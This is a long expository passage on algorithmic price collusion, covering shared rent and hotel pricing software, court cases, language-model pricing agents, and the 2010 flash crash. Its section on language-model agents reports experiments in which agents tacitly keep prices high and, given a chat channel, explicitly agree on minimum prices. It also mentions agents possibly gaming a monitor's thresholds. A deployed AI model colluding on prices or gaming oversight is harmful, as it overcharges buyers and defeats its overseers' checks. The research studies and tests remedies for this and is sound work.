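The benefit is likely to vary by product. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied sellers whose algorithms choose advertising as well as prices. Prices rose above the competitive level where shoppers compared more products (Knowledge at Wharton, *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*). Berman says people compare much more when buying electronics than when buying toothpaste, for which advertising matters more. Electronics may therefore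 need closer monitoring, although one might expect comparison shopping to keep prices down.

One remedy for unequal speed is to let all sellers change prices only at the same moments. In Brown and MacKay's model, this restores the competitive price, provided the programs don't also follow rules based on each other's prices. But the five allergy-drug retailers ran separate websites, so no single marketplace could have imposed a common timetable. A government could impose one, but margins went up after Germany limited petrol price rises, which is a reason to test such a rule before relying on it.

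## Shared pricing software for flats and hotel rooms

Many American landlords and some casino-hotels get price recommendations from the same software supplier as their competitors, and send it data they would normally keep private. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for flats. Rainmaker, a program the software company Cendyn acquired in 2019, recommends hotel room rates. Lawsuits allege that both products helped rivals avoid undercutting each other. If the allegations are true, people designed and sold the software for that purpose, and somebody may well be to blame.

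### From a landlord's records to a recommended rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the US government's settlement with RealPage, describes how the software works. RealPage's two main pricing products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, take data from the programs landlords use to collect rent and manage leases. The data includes rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage trains models on this data to predict how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for a flat and how likely a current tenant is to renew. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand at each building and recommends a rent for each type of flat, which the landlord can accept or override. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite a report that managers accept 80–90% of the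 recommendations.

Pooled data does not have to lead to high prices. In the two-seller market where q = 1 − p + 0.5r, a supplier with both sellers' records could calculate each seller's best price given its rival's, and recommend the competitive price of 0.667. It could also calculate what happens when both prices rise together, and recommend the joint-profit price of 1. Calder-Wang and Kim say it is unclear which calculation RealPage's software makes.

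The second calculation amounts to counting a rival's profit as one's own. Suppose the software maximises each seller's profit plus a share τ of its rival's. Both prices settle at

p = 2/(3 − τ),

which is 0.667 when τ is 0 and 1 when τ is 1. Sellers who misjudge demand because their prices have moved together end up with the same formula, with s in place of τ. Prices alone therefore cannot show whether a supplier set out to maximise joint profit or simply estimated demand badly.

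At a recommended price of 1, either seller could still gain by overriding the software and undercutting the other. A shared supplier can make this less tempting. Each seller may know that its rival uses the same software and usually follows its recommendations. The supplier sees signed leases as well as advertised rents, so discounts are harder to hide. The supplier can also make overriding inconvenient, or build in rules that favour high prices. The Justice Department says RealPage's software had "guardrails" that overrode the model in ways that tended to push rivals' rents above the competitive level.

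A shared supplier can recommend a high price to all its customers on the first day, whereas independent programs have to find high prices by trial and error and may have learned different conventions if they trained separately. The economist Joseph Harrington has argued that suppliers should still prefer to recommend competitive prices, because high ones could put off new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices rise as more landlords join, which could help a supplier keep its existing customers.

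### Better forecasts or coordination?

Landlords might also charge more because the software predicts demand better. To separate the two effects, Calder-Wang and Kim used rents and occupancy for buildings in 50 US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They searched old surveys, press releases and social media to find out which management companies had adopted which software. By 2019, adopters ran about a quarter of the 37,216 buildings and a third of the flats.

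The two explanations predict different patterns.

| | Adopters compared with others in a recession | Adopters compared with others in a boom | Adopters where more neighbours use the same software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecasting | Lower rents, fuller buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction |
| Coordination | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings | Higher rents, emptier buildings |

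During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents than similar buildings and had fewer empty flats, so the software did help them respond to falling demand. During the recovery they charged more and had more empty flats, which fits both coordination and better responses to demand. The comparison between neighbourhoods favours coordination, because adopters charged higher rents and had more empty flats where more buildings used the same software. Strong local demand could explain the higher rents, but it should have filled the flats. Differences in local costs could still explain both the higher rents and the empty flats.

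Calder-Wang and Kim estimated renters' demand in ten cities. A typical building that raised its rent by 1% would lose about 3.3% of its tenants, but if all the buildings in the data did so, they would lose only 1.3%. The researchers then calculated the costs each building would have to have under two assumptions, first that landlords maximised their own profits, and then that all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Under the correct assumption, unexplained differences in cost should be unrelated to things that affect only pricing power, such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

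For 2009–2017, this test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar users and, separately, among users of Lease Rent Options, a competing product. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, both above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. The test found no significant coordination between the two groups. RealPage bought Lease Rent Options in December 2017, and for the next two years the test could not distinguish full coordination across the merged group from competition. RealPage had apparently not combined the two products.

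Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the average adopter's rent in 2019, up from about $14 in 2009. Across the 4.2 million flats using such software, that comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper's figure is $1.5 billion. In Seattle in 2009, the software lowered adopters' rents overall because its response to the recession outweighed a small coordination effect. By 2019, its response to market conditions and the coordination effect were both raising rents.

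The strongest evidence that the software mattered is the finding that coordination occurred among landlords using the same product but not between users of the two different products. Landlords who colluded in some other way would have had no reason to group themselves by software supplier. But the $25 figure depends on the demand estimates, and the study cannot show how the coordination arose. If the estimates are right, a landlord could have gained, at least briefly, by charging less than the rent that maximized joint profit. The high rents must then have lasted because landlords expected rivals to respond, or because they trusted the recommendations and did not look for a better price.

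Pooling data may also change rents without any coordination. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), develops a way to identify rents that are too high for shared information alone to explain. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol doubt that landlords have much to gain from coordinating. According to PYMNTS, they argue that a nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival, so the two barely compete. They think this could explain why the $25 estimate is so small.

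### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in its Rainmaker ruling, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), that a violation requires some form of agreement, such as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Similar prices alone are not enough, because firms can arrive at them independently. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement must also point to "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market.

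An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal *per se*, so a court need not ask whether it did any good. For most other restraints, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Two sellers whose separate programs each learn to charge high prices might have neither made an agreement nor knowingly cooperated.

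Plaintiffs have more grounds for alleging collusion when competitors use the same supplier. They can allege a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which the supplier is the hub and its customers are the spokes. Besides the contracts between the supplier and each customer, they have to show an agreement among the competitors themselves, known as the "rim".

### The case against RealPage

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords had agreed to share private data through RealPage and to use software that aligned their rents. According to the complaint, RealPage and the landlords knew what the software was for and spoke of a rising tide lifting all ships, and competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings for RealPage users. The government also accused RealPage of monopolising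 the market for such software, arguing that rival suppliers could not match its store of private data.

RealPage settled the US Department of Justice's antitrust suit in November 2025. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported in May 2026 that a federal judge had approved the deal. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continued, according to WSOC-TV.

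The settlement sets different data rules for training a model and for using it to recommend rents. When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only the landlord's own private data and public information. RealPage may train models on other landlords' private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, which prevents them from learning about a particular local market. RealPage may not hinder landlords from overriding recommendations, and any limits on rent increases must match those on decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

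RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department stops most of the data sharing at the centre of the case, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* was too harsh in saying it gave algorithmic price-fixing "a green light". But the settlement binds only RealPage and still allows software to react to public rents. A program that learned to match every advertised price cut, as the software at German petrol stations may have done, would need no private data.

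Tenants have also sued, and the federal court in Tennessee handling their claims was reluctant to treat the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing. As *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains, the court chose the rule of reason because of "imperfections" in the alleged conspiracy. Landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed over all their pricing decisions. Greystar, the largest US apartment manager, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. That is less than $9 for each of the more than 820,000 units it manages nationwide, or about a third of the estimated effect on one month's rent.

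### Las Vegas and Atlantic City

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the first appellate ruling on shared pricing software, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit against Cendyn and several Las Vegas hotels. The plaintiffs had claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations, but they dropped this claim on appeal, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic pricing first appellate decision settlement and new legislation part 2*. They still argued that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. According to MLex's *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed* (2025), the court found that neither the terms nor the operation of the licences restrained competition. A price rise after several competitors choose the same supplier was not enough to show such a restraint.

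On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar lawsuit against Cendyn and casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The court considered whether the hotels had plausibly agreed with each other, a question the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped. The complaint alleges that each hotel sent Rainmaker its current, private prices and occupancy, knew that the others did the same, and followed the recommendations 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override a price, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so. A former Cendyn executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

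The judges found the hotels' prices suspicious because casinos have an extra reason to fill their rooms. In the two-seller market, if each sale also brought in 0.2 of gambling profit, the competitive price would fall from 0.667 to 0.533. Yet the Atlantic City hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The court could think of no explanation except collusion. A footnote in its ruling suggests another, that cheap rooms may have become a less useful way to attract gamblers because gambling's share of the industry's revenue fell from about 72% in 2017 to 55% in 2019.

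The lower court had dismissed the case partly because the plaintiffs did not show how Rainmaker pooled the hotels' data. The Third Circuit replied that the plaintiffs could not be expected to explain private software before gaining access to it. The court gave little weight to the hotels' power to override Rainmaker's prices, since they allegedly accepted 90% of them. It also gave little weight to the fact that the hotels had adopted the software over 14 years, because the alleged conspiracy lay in how they used it from 2018 on, and its ability to coordinate prices could have developed after some hotels had signed up.

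Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts that the Supreme Court might have to resolve. The Supreme Court had declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026. The conflict is narrower than the outcomes suggest, because the Las Vegas ruling concerned separate contracts with a supplier, while the Third Circuit's concerned an alleged agreement among competitors. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* adds that the Las Vegas complaint lacked facts pointing to such an agreement. The Third Circuit decided only that the case can proceed and made no finding about how Rainmaker works.

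The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that supported the hotels, asked the court whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same formulas. The judges agreed that sharing software should not in itself be illegal. This case was different because the hotels allegedly pooled private data and were confident that nobody would undercut the resulting prices. By that reasoning, two sellers using separate Q-learning programs would be unlikely to be found liable.

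### Reaching prices that nobody agreed on

California and New York passed laws on shared pricing software in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers any "common pricing algorithm", a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It bars firms from using one in a conspiracy or coercing others to adopt its recommendations. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs under the state's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law covers only housing but is stricter. It treats a landlord as having agreed not to compete if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents with software that combines several landlords' data and recommends prices. Neither law was written for rivals whose separate programs learn to keep prices high.

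Article 102 of the same treaty offers a possible route that requires no agreement. It prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published in September, confirm that several firms can hold such a position together through tacit coordination. Under the guidelines, the Commission considers whether firms can reach a common understanding, monitor each other and deter deviations, and whether outsiders or customers could disrupt the arrangement. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that authorities have rarely used Article 102 this way, but that the Commission thinks doing so may be warranted in some situations, such as when firms use algorithms.

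Such a case would be difficult because the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, whereas pricing programs mainly harm customers directly. The European Commission says its principles for assessing dominance also apply to excessive prices, but an authority would still have to prove that the prices were abusive. Sellers who merely misjudge demand would probably escape liability, because they are not deterring anyone.

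Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing rules that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones, whether or not firms have agreed to use them. A regulator could look for such rules in a program's code, or feed the program simulated prices and observe its responses. Harrington, Calvano and colleagues later proposed that authorities audit pricing algorithms. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a test like theirs could help an authority decide which software to investigate.

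A ban of this kind could catch ordinary competition. In the two-seller market, when a rival cuts its price from 1 to 0.75, a competing seller lowers its own from 0.75 to 0.6875, while a colluding seller that matches cuts lowers its own from 1 to 0.75. Both respond to the cut, and the competing seller ends up with the lower price. An auditor who knew the demand for these goods could tell the two programs apart by the size of the response. But if the goods were identical, a competing seller would also match cuts in full, because otherwise it would lose every customer. A firm that feared prosecution might leave its price unchanged when a rival cut, which would hurt buyers.

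One way to limit this risk is to target narrower features. McQuade (2025) recommends laws that target the critical features of RealPage's arrangement and leave the rest largely alone. A regulator could also look for programs that match price cuts but ignore price rises, as the German petrol stations increasingly seemed to do. This would miss Q-learning sellers that punish rises as well as cuts. Software that keeps prices high without threats may also show no sign of doing so in its code. Den Boer and colleagues think regulators need not yet worry much about independent learners, because they learn so slowly. That reasoning doesn't apply to a shared supplier, which can coordinate its customers' prices without waiting for their programs to learn.

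## Language-model agents that set prices

When competitors share a pricing supplier, their contracts and data transfers provide evidence of the link. Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses the price, can reach high prices quickly without any such link. Unlike a Q-learning seller, a large language model starts with general knowledge of pricing from the text it was trained on. Its owner can describe the job in a few sentences of plain English and start using it the same day.

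In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed language-model agents in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods. At one price a day, that is ten months, while the Q-learners would have needed more than 2,000 years to settle.

### Two prompts in one market

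Two agents compete in each run. The competitive price is again about 1.473, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.925. Every period, each agent receives a prompt with its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, both sellers' prices over the past 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. The model has no memory between periods, so the agent also writes down its plans and insights, which become part of its next prompt. The agents cannot exchange messages, and the prompt does not mention collusion.

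Fish and colleagues used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts make the user's long-run profit the top priority and instruct the agent to explore many strategies. The first adds that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encourages risky or aggressive experiments and states that a seller who charges less than the competitor usually sells more units.

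Prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level with both prompts. The second prompt produced an average price of 1.69 and a profit gain of about 55%. The first prompt led to much higher prices, some above 1.925, and profits close to the monopoly level. The extra fact in the second prompt does not explain the gap, because agents with either prompt answered "Yes" 20 times out of 20 when asked whether undercutting sells more.

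Prices stayed high when demand fluctuated, when one seller had a better product, and when the two sellers used different prompts. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit gain was 43%. A model two years newer than GPT-4 therefore still overcharged, though it earned less.

Impatience should undermine tacit collusion, so Fish and colleagues also tried a version of the second prompt in which they told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. The average price only fell from 1.689 to 1.685. But they did not specify how strong the preference should be. A seller that gives next period's profit a weight of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, yet is easily patient enough to collude.

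### Warnings about price wars

The agents wrote out their plans, which gives researchers evidence that a Q-learner's table of numbers doesn't. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences, 239 of which mentioned a price war. Using a program that compares meanings, they classed 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the first prompt, which had produced the higher prices.

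To test whether such text affects prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence advising it to avoid steep or constant price cuts because of the risk of a price war, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. They did this with three such sentences, in 12 periods, for both agents in all 42 runs. The 3,024 new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the originals, which is about 4% of a monopolist's markup of 0.925, although the paper rounds it to 5%. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

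Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, because both tests erased them and prices moved in opposite directions. The content of a plan therefore influences the next price. It is less clear whether concern about a price war affected the price, because each of the three sentences also contained an instruction not to cut prices too much, and the agent may simply have followed it. Testing a sentence with the same instruction but no mention of a price war would have separated the two explanations.

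The test also covers only one price at a time, between periods 2 and 13, so it cannot establish why prices were high 250 periods later. Fewer than 0.3% of the original sentences mentioned price wars. The inserted sentences raised prices by only 0.020 for agents given the first prompt, compared with 0.058 for the others. Fish and colleagues suggest from this that the first prompt makes agents avoid price wars even when their plans don't mention them. But agents that already charge high prices may have less reason to raise them further, whatever made the prices high.

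The prices are also ambiguous. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent typically lowered its own by about 0.01 with the first prompt and about 0.002 with the second. Fish and colleagues regard this as consistent with reward and punishment, but ordinary competition would produce a stronger reaction, since a seller charging its best reply in this market would lower its price by about 0.04. A forced price cut, like the one Calvano and colleagues used, would be a better test.

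### Four sellers and four model families

Differences between sellers might prevent collusion. Sellers that cannot communicate have to find the same high price and predict each other's reactions, which should be easier for copies of one program. Consistent with this, Q-learners lost most of their extra profit when first paired with a program they had not trained with.

Lee tested the idea with language models in a market of four sellers. The sellers ran the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, and used a shortened version of the first prompt. Lee tested eleven combinations: four with a single model, six with two models running two sellers each, and one with all four models. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes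 joint profit is 2.05.

| Models in the market | Average profit gain | Average of the same models in their own markets | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79% | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini | 72% | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 24% | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −15% | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 1.82 | 14 |
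| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because, in most runs, their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. This left buyers worse off on average than a cartel would have. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stopped changing at 3.00, also far above the monopoly level.

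Every Gemini seller in every run opened at exactly 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar uniformity in other tasks, such as a software project in which 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies of a model may therefore start at a common price without having to search for one.

In Lee's markets, prices mostly fell from these opening levels for about 30 periods. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers rarely changed them. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers cut their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. A seller that drops to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period. If rivals were as slow to respond to a cut of that size, undercutting would be profitable and the high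 price would not be an equilibrium. The high price would last only because no seller tried a deep enough cut, much as it does among sellers who misjudge demand.

In Lee's data, the phrase "price war" appeared in 53% of the DeepSeek sellers' notes and 4% of the Claude sellers', yet the Claude markets were far more profitable. This does not contradict the finding about GPT-4, because sellers in a price war naturally mention it more. But an investigator could not identify the more collusive model by counting such phrases.

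Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most profitable market combined Gemini and Claude. The market with all four models came close to competition, and buyers kept 94% of what they would have lost to a monopoly. However, after correction for testing seven mixtures, the gap between this market and the single-model ones was narrowly statistically significant on one test and not significant on the other.

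In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) also found that, in a market where sellers choose quantities, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A competition authority therefore shouldn't assume that two sellers are competing just because they bought their agents from different companies.

Differences between models did affect who gained. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's profit gain was 87% and Gemini's 59%. Across all pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. Similarly, Fish and colleagues had found that an agent with the second prompt undercut a rival with the first and earned more. In Lee's markets, a firm that copied its most profitable rival would switch to DeepSeek, but if every firm did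 so, the profit gain would fall to 24%.

### Agents that can exchange messages

In the experiments of Fish and colleagues and of Lee, sellers could see each other's prices but could not otherwise communicate. Anthropic ran a pricing game with and without messages, in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

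Without direct messages, the agents used a public board of listings to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but does not report how far prices were above cost or which models took part. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, and the explicit agreements are much clearer evidence, because competing sellers of identical goods would also end up at the same price, though a low one.

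Other experiments suggest that agents readily use a communication channel to collude when they have one. The online post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which the goal was to maximise cumulative profit and the prompt did not suggest collusion. Models from every major developer repeatedly used an optional chat to form cartels. One agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which models also colluded through available channels.

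Whether agents exchange messages or only see each other's prices matters for both law and prevention. A message that proposes a minimum price looks like the agreement that US cartel law requires, although a court would still have to decide whether an agent's promise binds a firm that never asked for it. A firm can block or record messages between agents, but it cannot hide its prices from rivals without also hiding them from customers. Blocking messages would therefore not have stopped the high prices that Lee and Fish et al. observed.

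### Warnings, fines and a new competitor

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning that someone was monitoring the market with two stronger measures, using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market of Fish and colleagues.

The second measure was a penalty based on expected damages. The simulation subtracted φX from each seller's profit, where X is the seller's accumulated overcharge and φ is the probability of detection, which rises with the average price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only the reduced profits. For the third measure, Garra added a competitor that charged random prices around the original competitive price.

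| Measure | Average price, first prompt | Average price, second prompt | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 1.398 | 1.473 |
| Warning | 1.582 | 1.453 | 1.473 |
| Penalty | 1.508 | 1.432 | 1.473 |
| Random competitor | 1.325 | 1.290 | 1.38 |

With the first prompt, the warning removed 58% of the overcharge and the penalty removed 86%. The random competitor pushed prices even below the new, lower competitive price. The second prompt produced no overcharge, so with this model, changing the wording worked better than the warning or the penalty. Garra ran each combination only seven times, and the results for one model may not hold for others. GPT-4 charged supracompetitive prices with either prompt.

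The penalty would also be hard to apply outside a simulation. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly, whereas a regulator would have to estimate it from incomplete data on demand and costs. Adding a competitor that sets its prices at random avoids that problem, but someone would have to run it as a real business.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also compared a written prohibition with financial penalties. They used a Cournot market, in which sellers choose quantities and the total determines the price. Two sellers offer two goods, and each can make a different one more cheaply. The sellers can collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on its cheaper good and leaving the other to its rival.

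One group of agents received no rules, and another received a written ban on collusion. For the third group, a program checked quantities and market shares for signs of coordination. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Sellers could regain good standing. Each group had 90 runs, spread over three models and the three pairs of them. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

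| Rules | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score for all six models and pairs, but only with constant enforcement. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and intervened in 81 of the 90 runs.

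It is harder to tell whether buyers would have benefited, because the score measures how specialised the sellers are and how concentrated each good's production is, not how much buyers pay. In the market, which comes from an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, the price of each good is 100 − Q/2, where Q is its total output. A unit costs 40 for the cheaper producer to make and 50 for the other seller. If the sellers compete, the cheaper producer makes 46.7 units of each good, the other makes 26.7, and the price is 63.3. If they fully divide the market, the cheaper producer makes 60 units, the other makes none, and the price is 70.

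Lin and colleagues found that their agents often settled near 80 and 5 units. That would count as severe collusion on the new study's scale, even though the price would be 57.5, lower than under competition. Two sellers that each cut their output of both goods by the same proportion would raise prices but score zero on that scale.

The monitoring program also relied partly on the same measures as the score, so agents may have learned to satisfy the monitor without competing harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game the monitor's fixed thresholds. Sellers' total profits fell by 16%, but that drop includes the fines they paid. The study is good evidence that penalties change the behaviour they target. Garra's experiment is smaller but gives more direct evidence that penalties can lower prices.

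### How closely the experiments resemble real shops

The simulated sellers face fixed costs and usually stable demand, and they see every rival's price. No newcomer can undercut them, except Garra's random entrant. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market omits many real-world complications and that they tested only one run length. Real owners can give an agent better data, connect it to a program that estimates demand, or limit the prices it may charge. Better estimates could help an agent see that undercutting is profitable, but could also help it find the price that maximises joint profit.

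A shop owner would probably be quick to correct some of the pricing seen in the laboratory. The Gemini sellers that froze their price at 3.00 earned less than half of competitive profits, and an owner would notice that most of the customers had gone. An owner whose Claude agent charges a steady 1.91 and earns a good profit has no such reason to intervene. The outcomes most likely to last in real shops are therefore those in which sellers profit at their customers' expense.

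Identical prompts may be a realistic assumption. OpenAI's GPT Store, where people share customised chatbots, already offers several that help users set prices, and competing sellers who pick the same one would give their agents the same instructions. But Lee used only one prompt and the cheapest models, and expects the ranking of model families to change as developers release new models. An authority would therefore have to keep repeating the tests to know how current agents behave.

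Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and got the answer that it would not and that such conduct was illegal and unethical. Several cautious merchants could ask the same question, get the same answer, use the model in good faith and still overcharge their customers. A large retailer that could have tested the agent in a simulated market first has less excuse for relying on that answer.

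## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Damage in financial markets can be over before anyone understands it, whereas a shop owner has days or weeks to notice that a pricing agent is misbehaving. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell 5–6% in under five minutes and soon regained most of the loss, without any news that could explain either movement. Part of the selling came from a program that followed a fixed rule. The other trading programs active that day are private, and nobody has shown that any of them learned from experience. The crash is therefore evidence about how simple automated rules interact, but provides little evidence about programs that learn.

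### From 2:32 to 3:08

The E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. With the index at 1,100, one contract is worth $55,000. An investor who owns shares can hedge by selling E-minis, which earns roughly what the shares lose when the index falls. The E-mini trades only in an electronic order book in Chicago, where no intermediary has a duty to keep buying and selling.

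Share prices had been weak all day, partly because of worries about Greece's debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Each minute, the program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sales went through. This account comes from a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length. The regulators did not name the seller, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

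In that quotation, Kirilenko and colleagues label 2:32 as Central Time. This must be a mistake, because they date the fall to between 1:32 and 1:45:28 Central. CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, also puts the lowest price at 1:45:28 Central. The sale therefore began at 2:32 Eastern Time, about an hour and a half before the stock exchanges closed. The prices below come from an early draft of *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011).

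| Eastern time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070, then 1,062 | The price drops in jumps |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056 | The exchange's software halts trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The E-mini has regained nearly all of its loss |

The E-mini lost 6.4% in less than 14 minutes, most of it after about 2:42. The exchange's software halts trading when the next trade would move the price by more than 6 points, and it did so when the next trade would have moved the price by 6.5. By then the order book contained offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the halt, and the price began to climb quickly five seconds after it ended.

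Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to the stock market. They bought cheap E-minis and sold shares or units of SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the shares in the index. Some shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, report that Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then traded at $39.51 a minute later. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

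Some shares traded at extreme prices because many investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls below a set level. With most buyers gone, some of these orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that intermediaries had posted at prices like one cent and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

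### How the program sped itself up

The 9% rule limits the program to a small share of the market's volume, but the program's own sales count towards that volume and so raise the amount it can sell. An intermediary that buys a contract from the program may sell it within seconds to another intermediary, who sells it again, and every resale lets the program sell more in the next minute. An economist pointed out this loop in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), an online post written as the regulators' report came out. Economists at the CFTC called the rapid reselling "hot potato volume".

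A simplified example shows how strong the loop can be. Suppose trading unconnected with the program comes to B contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times, counting the first sale. If total volume is V, the program sells 0.09V and adds 0.09kV to the volume. So V = B + 0.09kV, which gives

V = B/(1 − 0.09k).

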